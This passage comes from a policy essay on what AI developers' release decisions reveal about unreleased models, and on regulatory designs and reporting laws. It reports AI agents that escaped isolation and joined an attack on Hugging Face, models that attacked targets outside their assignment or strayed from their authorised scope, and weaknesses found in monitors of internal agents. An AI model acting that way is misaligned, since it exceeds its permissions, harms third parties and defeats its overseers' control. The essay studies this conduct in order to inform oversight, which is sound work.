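The government let Anthropic offer Mythos Preview to selected partners for two months, but acted within three days of a public launch. A developer might conclude that limited releases are safer, and sell its best models only to approved customers or keep them in-house. A rough calculation with invented payoffs suggests that the 19-day shutdown was too short to have this effect by itself. Suppose a full release earns 10 over a 91-day quarter and a limited one earns 6. A 19-day shutdown would lose the developer about 2.1, so even a developer certain of another one would prefer the full release. The limited release would earn more only if the shutdown lasted more than 36 days. The threat of an indefinite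 ban could have more influence, and so could the harm to a company's reputation with customers who depend on its models.

Keeping a model in-house does not fully shield a developer from regulation either. The June order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it applied to internal use. The earlier examples, which assume that the regulator has no power over unreleased systems, are therefore too simple when a government is willing to use export law this way. It is unknown whether courts would have upheld the order.

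Another possible lesson is that developers should consult the government early, though they can't rely on an approval that the government doesn't admit to giving. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the GPT-5.6 launch since before the Fable shutdown, and that the government then asked it to start with a small group of approved partners. OpenAI agreed but wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default. The limits ended within weeks, according to a later Axios report, also titled *Scoop* (2026), so OpenAI avoided an abrupt withdrawal. But Anthropic had also consulted the government and believed it had approval. White House officials even disputed that they had "cleared" GPT-5.6, saying no clearance was necessary.

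The government learned little from the restriction of GPT-5.6, but everyone else, including rival developers, could infer that officials had seen something that worried them. A source told Axios that the reason for the restriction was "Mythos-like" capability.

Developers might also conclude that openness about danger invites harsher treatment, since Anthropic had warned more loudly than its rivals about its model's hacking ability. GPT-5.6 is some evidence against this, because the government also restricted that model after seeing a similar capability in it. In these two cases, strong models attracted restrictions whether or not their developers publicised the danger. When strength itself attracts restrictions, developers gain by hiding it, provided they can also hide it from government testers.

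Anthropic continued to release models afterwards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company released Fable 5.1 generally and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners. This was the same division as in June. The shutdown may have contributed to the later debate inside both companies about reserving their best models for internal use, but the people Mills interviewed expressed fears about the models themselves.

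### OpenAI's unreleased models

In the second half of 2026 outsiders learned a good deal about OpenAI's internal systems, mostly from sources other than its releases. The first source was an accident, a break-in between 11 and 13 July at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that AI agents it had been testing for hacking ability were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages, and about 700 had joined the attack.

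Outsiders could not have inferred any of this from OpenAI's release decisions. The company was not hiding the attack during those first days, because it did not yet know that its agents were involved. It and the public learned from the incident at almost the same time. But incidents are a poor substitute for inspection, because they reveal systems that are both capable and badly contained, and would not have revealed equally dangerous systems at a developer with better containment.

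OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in stages. On 7 August, the company warned that it could not rule out that the model had reached *Critical*, the top level on its own scale of dangerous capabilities. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that the model had reached this level for cybersecurity. Two days later, it began the release with a limited set of organisations and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users within days. Outsiders could learn of the danger from OpenAI's statements but not from the staged launch alone, which ordinary caution or a shortage of chips could also have explained.

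Ordinary users could not have confirmed those statements, because the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The UK AI Security Institute tested an earlier version with those safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute could test GPT-6 Astra without those safeguards only because OpenAI had given it access before the launch.

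Outsiders learned from press reports such as Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Without those reports and the company's statement, outsiders would have seen only that October passed without a launch, just as they would have if no such model existed.

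In October OpenAI demonstrated an unreleased model's mathematical ability by publishing 722 of its manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that the remaining papers could contain errors. Unlike a selected test score, a checked proof is just as valid if the company left out many failed attempts. But outsiders do not know how many attempts failed, which would show how reliable the model is and how much each success costs. The manuscripts also reveal little about whether the model can attack computer networks, the capability that most concerned the government in June.

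### Where the information came from

| Case | What outsiders saw | What the decision alone supported | Main source of further information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Release in stages | The developer was cautious | Company statements, then public testing |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Release of the weaker ChatGPT | Nothing about GPT-4 | Company statement at release |
| First Claude, 2022–23 | No product | Nothing, or that there was no model | Company statement and an employee |
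| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Access for selected partners | Weak evidence of danger | System card and outside tests |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Public launch with strict safeguards, then withdrawal | The developer trusted its safeguards | Amazon's test and statements by both sides |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Access for approved partners | Officials were worried | Company statement and unnamed sources |
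| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face | No release decision | Incident and investigations |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Brief staged launch | Very little | Company statements and a government test |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No launch | Nothing | Press report and company statement |
| Mathematical model, October 2026 | Manuscripts but no model | The developer had a reason to hold it | The manuscripts |

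In every case, outsiders learned more about capability from another source than from the release decision. The decisions were more useful for prompting investigation, because a restriction gives testers, reporters and officials a reason to ask why the company imposed it. But company statements appear in eight of the ten rows, and companies choose what to include in them.

The table also overstates how often outsiders learn the truth, because it can include only cases in which something became public. A model that a company used for a year and then deleted without anyone outside hearing of it would not appear, and no one can count such models.

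The known cases could greatly understate how often developers want to keep unreleased systems secret. Suppose that developers have 50 unreleased systems and are willing to talk about 20 of them, and that leaks or accidents reveal one in ten of the other 30. Outsiders then know of 23 systems, including 3 (13%) that developers wanted to keep secret. Among all 50 systems, the share is 60%.

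## Rules and reports that make release decisions more informative

In the earlier game with one release decision, the regulator could restrict only released systems, but the US government's order of June 2026 also covered internal use. If a regulator can also restrict unreleased systems, a strong developer can no longer escape restrictions by holding its system back, and the regulator can no longer learn anything from which developers do so.

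### Restrictions on held systems

Suppose the regulator in that game can also limit how a developer's staff use a held system. With invented numbers, the payoffs to the developer become:

| | Release, no restriction | Release, then restriction | Hold, no restriction | Hold, then restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An ordinary developer never gains by holding, because even a restricted release is worth 1 to it. If only strong developers held, the regulator would recognise and restrict them, and they would get 1 instead of the 3 from a restricted release. In the game's only equilibrium, therefore, both types release, the regulator's belief stays at the prior of 0.6, and the regulator restricts every release.

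In the original game, a third of the strong developers held, which revealed that they were strong. The regulator now loses that evidence, but it is still better off. Suppose it gains 1 by restricting a strong developer and loses 1 by restricting an ordinary one. In the original game it gained nothing on average, because half of the releases it could restrict came from strong developers and half from ordinary ones. Now, out of 100 developers, it restricts 60 strong ones and 40 ordinary ones, for a net gain of 20. However, ordinary developers' expected payoff falls from 2 to 1.

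Wider authority should come with inspection, which would replace the lost evidence. If inspectors could identify every developer's type, the regulator would restrict only the 60 strong ones and gain 60 instead of 20, so inspection would be worth up to 0.4 per developer. The gain would still be 48 if inspectors missed one strong developer in five.

### A cap based on the regulator's own knowledge

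A regulator may also do well without learning what the developer knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, by developing it further or deploying it more widely, and cannot scale it back down. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which at the start. People learn about it both by scaling it up, which risks irreversible harm, and by waiting, which delays the benefits.

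The firm learns at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing than society to take risks, because it bears less of any harm or keeps more of any gain.

One recommended policy is an *adaptive speed limit*. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it ran the project itself with only its own information, and caps the firm at that level. The firm can choose any scale up to the cap, and the regulator neither taxes nor rewards that choice. The cap can rise as time passes or as use of the technology produces new evidence.

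Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy has a better worst case than the cap, whatever the firm might learn privately. In the worst case, the firm knows no more than the regulator, and no policy can beat the regulator running the project itself. They also prove that the cap never does worse than this. A firm that stays below the cap has learned something discouraging or is waiting to learn more. Society gains from this caution too, because it loses more than the firm if the technology is harmful.

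In an invented example with a single release, the firm and society each gain 1 if the system is beneficial. If it is harmful, the firm loses 1 and society loses 2. The regulator puts the probability of harm at 0.2, so it expects society to gain 0.4 (0.8 − 0.4) and allows the release. The firm then runs a private test. One time in four, the result raises the firm's estimate of the probability of harm to 0.6. Otherwise, the estimate falls to 0.07. After the bad result, the firm expects to lose 0.2 by releasing, so it withholds the system, which spares society an expected loss of 0.8. Society's average gain rises from 0.4 to 0.6, although the regulator never sees the test.

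Suppose the regulator treats every hold as a sign of danger and responds with measures that cost the firm 0.3. After a bad test result, the firm loses less by releasing than by holding, so it releases a system that it thinks is probably harmful. The speed limit avoids this because the regulator takes no action against a firm that stays below the cap. It also makes a hold better evidence of bad news, since the firm has no regulatory reason to release a system it distrusts.

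The ratchet effect arises because regulators can't promise to ignore what they learn, but a speed limit doesn't need such a promise. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy *time-consistent* if the regulator never reaches a point where another policy would sometimes do better and never do worse, whatever the firm knows and wants. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that is both time-consistent and has the best worst case, given uncertainty about the firm's knowledge and preferences. Other policies with the same worst case use the same cap but may pay the firm to approach it. The regulator would later want to drop those payments, because without them the firm stops sooner when it gets bad news.

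*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), an earlier version of the theory, leaves out learning by waiting. It recommends a fixed fee and a hard quota, with no further tax below the quota. It also explains why a tax that rises with the scale of the technology can fail badly. If the danger is a rare disaster, each month without one makes the firm slightly more confident. The firm may always be just confident enough to continue at a level of risk that the regulator would never accept, and only a quota will stop it.

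The main assumption behind speed limits is that a developer goes slower than the rules allow only when caution is also good for society. This assumption fails when an AI developer withholds a useful system from the public to keep an advantage over its rivals. The main practical weakness is that the regulator must be able to see how far the technology has advanced. A developer could stay below the limit in public and exceed it in-house, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how to monitor and enforce the limit.

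### A trial before approval

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, consider private beliefs rather than private test results. In their model, developers expect their systems to do less harm to third parties than the rest of society expects, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic each developer is.

A tax on such harm, which economists usually recommend, fails here because the developer may expect less harm than the regulator does. Suppose users value a release at 5 and pay the developer that much. The regulator expects the release to cause harm of 8, and the developer expects harm of 3. If the developer has to pay for whatever harm occurs, it expects to earn 5 and pay 3, so it releases the system, although the regulator expects society to lose 3 on balance.

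The regulator could instead set the tax in advance, using its own estimate of the harm. But the developer's beliefs affect how much of the harm it expects to suffer itself and how many people it includes in a trial, so the right tax has to correct for the developer's optimism. If the regulator asks how optimistic the developer is, the developer will claim to be more pessimistic than it is, because pessimists pay less tax. A developer's public warnings about its own system could then be a way to lower its taxes.

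Guerreiro and colleagues show that a two-stage policy gives the best outcome for society without asking developers what they believe. The regulator first either approves a full release or requires a trial of limited size. After a trial, it uses the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. More than 50 financial regulators have adopted similar trials for new financial products.

Larger trials are more likely to reveal the harm but expose more people to it. In the model, a trial with μ users produces an answer with probability (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that guarantees one and α, which is below 1, measures how fast larger trials stop helping. The best size is

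μ = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ.

N is the whole population, and Λ is the value of an answer relative to the immediate loss from adding one user. Suppose α is 0.5, κ is 1,000 and N is 100,000. If the regulator estimates Λ at 0.01, it wants 250 users, enough for a 50% chance of an answer. A more optimistic developer that estimates Λ at 0.016 would choose 640.

Under this policy, every developer sells as many licences as the regulator allows, whatever it believes, so its choice reveals nothing and the regulator learns only from the trial. This requires that everyone can see the results and that the developer can reverse the release. Both conditions are doubtful for AI, because a developer can train a system to behave well during a trial and nobody can recall published weights. The policy also depends on the developer submitting the system, so the regulator learns little about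 systems that a company never plans to sell.

### Liability for too little testing

A regulator can also wait until something goes wrong and then penalise a developer that tested too little. In 2019 a California court ordered the paint maker Sherwin-Williams to pay for damage from lead paint sold decades earlier, ruling that paint makers knew or should have known of the danger. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) uses this case to introduce a model of a firm that decides how much evidence to gather before it launches or abandons a product. The firm starts with a private estimate of the risk. It pays a penalty only if the product does damage, and the penalty is capped well below the damage.

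Suppose a launch earns the firm 5 and is worth 10 to society. A dangerous product does damage of 100, but the firm pays at most 20. If it had to decide at once, the firm would launch whenever it put the probability of damage below 5/20, or 0.25. The launch would be worthwhile for society only if that probability was below 10/100, or 0.1. Poggi and Strulovici prove that the firm also gathers too little evidence before launching, even at the maximum penalty, as long as that penalty is a smaller multiple of the firm's profit (here 4) than the damage is of society's benefit (here 10).

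A regulator can make release decisions more informative by setting lower penalties for developers that launched on stronger evidence of safety. It doesn't have to ask developers for their private estimates beforehand, because any reasonable scheme that asks for them has an equivalent that doesn't. Under such rules, developers that start out more worried gather stronger evidence of safety before they launch, so a developer that demanded unusually strong evidence before a release probably began with doubts and has since found reasons to dismiss them.

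The model assumes that after an accident the regulator can see what evidence the firm had when it launched. Developers keep records of their tests, so this is plausible if the law makes them preserve those records. The model's weakest assumption for AI is that the firm can only launch or abandon its product. An AI developer can also keep a system for its staff, and if liability applies only to launched products, stricter penalties make this option more attractive. The penalties also give the regulator no information about a system kept for staff until that system causes visible damage.

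### Licences that keep unsafe systems off the market

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes licences under which providers of unsafe systems would choose to stay out of the market. A provider pays an entry fee for a licence, and the price it may then charge depends on how its service performs in tests. If the regulator sets the terms correctly, only a provider that meets the standard expects to earn back the fee.

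Suppose a system must refuse more than 95% of dangerous requests to meet the standard. The provider pays a fee of 9.5 and earns 10 if its system refuses a randomly chosen dangerous request, or nothing if it complies. A provider whose system refuses a share q of dangerous requests expects to earn 10q, which exceeds the fee only if q is above 0.95. As in Spence's job market, providers sort themselves because the same terms are worth more to those whose systems refuse more often. Holding back a release also becomes informative, because a provider that stays out probably expects its system to fail.

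Singh and colleagues prove that such licences exist only if the set of failing results is closed and convex. Convexity means that no random mixture of failing systems can pass. A list of requirements usually breaks this condition. Suppose a system must refuse more than 95% of hacking requests and more than 95% of requests about biological weapons. One system refuses 100% of the first kind and 91% of the second, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a provider that sends each request to one of the two at random refuses 95.5% of both kinds and passes, although it has improved neither. If the regulator rejects this result, it must also reject an honest provider whose single system scores 95.5% on both.

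Singh and colleagues assume that providers know how their services will perform and stay out of the market when they expect to lose money. This approach has a weakness for AI because the tests cover only the service on offer. A developer with a strong model can pass with a weakened version and use the original in-house, and a developer that doesn't want customers doesn't need a licence.

### What reporting laws reveal

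A regulator can avoid much of this guesswork by requiring developers to report on systems they haven't released. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires some of this reporting. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its stricter duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model, meaning it makes the model available to a third party for use. Sharing a model with outside evaluators or using it internally does not count as deployment, so a developer can avoid the public report by not releasing the model. Large developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

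Large developers must separately send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their systems, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the public has no right to see it. On a quarterly schedule, a system that a developer's staff started using just after one summary could go unmentioned for three months. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for at least five weeks before its announcement, so the announcement could easily have come before any summary that mentioned it.

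SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it defines them narrowly. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which caused no reported injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, would probably qualify only if the model had deceived its own developer to get around controls and the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

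By May 2026 Cal OES had opened a confidential portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Its first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027 and will contain only anonymised totals, so outsiders can't yet judge how informative the submissions are. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that California was still deciding how to implement the law in November. On 18 November the state recommended new legislation with safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

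New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency and incident reporting too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's is the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* cites the parts of the RAISE Act and the EU code that deal with internal use, and also describes several cases of outside testing:

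| Arrangement | What it reveals about unreleased systems | Who learns this, and when | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months | In force |
| RAISE Act | Similar summaries | New York State, every three months | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | How the developer has used a model, including to build or check other models | The EU's AI Office, in a report linked to the model's market launch | Voluntary |
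| Government testing | What a model and its safeguards can do | Government testers, usually before a release | Mostly voluntary |
| METR's review of internal models | Risks from the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | METR, which published a report in 2026 | Completed |
| Embedded evaluators | Potentially much of what staff can see | Outside evaluators, continuously | Pledged by two companies |

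Of the arrangements in the table, only the two state laws require developers to report regularly on systems they may never release. But they give the regulator only the developer's own summary. Outside testers can check such claims. One METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. Government testing before a release gives similar direct evidence, but it comes too late for a system already in internal use and never happens for one the company doesn't plan to release. The early access that Anthropic promised in the Fable 5 settlement has the same limits.

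Embedded evaluators could close this gap because they would see systems before the company decided whether to release them. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators in September 2026 and OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). These are promises rather than legal duties. How much a regulator would learn also depends on whether the evaluators could report to it without the company's permission.

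### What a report should contain

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* points out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies which facts about internal systems a developer must report. It recommends starting with four:

- how the internal systems' abilities differ from those of public ones
- what safety measures apply to them
- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and how it plans to respond
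- what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews

The paper recommends a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal systems changes significantly.

The first item is the most relevant to release decisions, because the regulator can learn from it whether a company has something stronger than its products. The paper's longer list also includes the share of computing power for running models that goes to internal ones, which helps the regulator judge whether a company is holding back a system because it is short of chips.

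Developers can reasonably object that such reports expose trade secrets. A description of an internal model may reveal a new training run long before any product appears, and figures for computing power reveal research strategy. Reports could also make companies race faster, because rivals that see a company shift its chips to internal research may do the same. To address both objections, the paper proposes publishing only a general summary and giving the details to regulators or auditors in confidence. This should work fairly well as long as nobody leaks the details, but it doesn't help a company whose practices would alarm the regulator itself.

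The paper also acknowledges that outsiders can't easily verify a report, but it argues that developers have little incentive to mislead because the report is a written record that others can later use against them. This seems too optimistic for a system that people outside the company might never examine.

### Opening internal models to rivals

A much stronger rule would require any company that uses a model internally to offer it to researchers at rival companies, and perhaps to independent evaluators. Its main purpose would be to slow the race to automate AI research, because a company that built a better research assistant would gain less from it if its rivals could use it too.

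Such a rule would also make holds easier to interpret. In the original one-decision game, a hold was alarming only because held systems were valuable to strong developers, and sharing them with rivals would reduce that value. Rivals also have the skill and equipment that regulators often lack to find out what a model can do. But they might exaggerate its dangers to get a competitor restricted, so the regulator would still need to check their claims.

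The rule has serious drawbacks. It would probably speed up AI progress at first by letting companies that had fallen behind catch up. With more companies in the lead, a slowdown would also be harder to arrange. Companies would still want to build strong coding models because they bring in a lot of revenue. They could evade the rule by giving rivals a weakened version or charging an absurdly high price. Officials would have to check that rivals got the same model the company's own staff used, and the US government currently lacks the technical capacity to enforce rules on internal use. If the rule covered only American companies, Chinese companies could continue without sharing anything.

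### Do reports bring back the incentive to hide?

If the regulator imposes restrictions because of what it reads in a report, a strong developer has a reason to make its report look ordinary. Leaving an internal system out of a confidential report is also cheaper than releasing a weakened product, because the developer loses no sales. In the earlier two-period example, a strong developer gave up 4 by releasing a weakened product.

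SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose an honest report would lead to restrictions that cost the developer $70 million, and a false one has a 0.2 probability of discovery. If discovery brings both the restrictions and a penalty F, the developer reports honestly only when

0.2 × (70 + F) > 70, so F > 280.

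The penalty would have to exceed $280 million. With a penalty of $1 million, the probability of discovery would have to be about 0.99. These restrictions are invented, and a company caught lying would also lose customers' and investors' trust. But $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the stricter duties cover.

SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer can also avoid violating its ban on false statements by not finding out the truth. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that pressure to publish may lead companies to examine their own practices less closely. Suppose again that a safety test gives a score from 0 to 1, with all scores equally likely, and the regulator restricts any system whose expected score is below 0.4. If developers must report every result,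 a developer that tests has a 40% chance of restriction. A developer that doesn't test keeps an expected score of 0.5 and avoids restriction, so no developer tests. When disclosure was voluntary, developers had an incentive to test.

The regulator can get developers to test by requiring tests as well as reports, or by treating an untested system as if it had scored 0. A developer then does better to test, since a 60% chance of avoiding restriction is better than none. SB 53 partly does this by requiring large developers to publish, and comply with, a framework describing how they assess the risks of internal use. But the developer writes the framework and may still test badly on purpose.

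Milder restrictions would also encourage honesty. If they cost the developer $35 million instead of $70 million, a $140 million penalty would be enough to deter lying. The adaptive speed limit removes the incentive to lie, because the cap doesn't depend on the developer's reports, but this also means the regulator can't act on a truthful warning.

If lies are more likely to be discovered, the regulator can deter them with a smaller penalty and still use what it learns. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they report serious dangers to the state attorney general or federal authorities. Embedded evaluators would make lies even harder to conceal. If whistleblowers and evaluators together raised the chance of discovery from 0.2 to 0.9, a penalty of about $8 million would deter the lie that previously required a penalty of $280 million.
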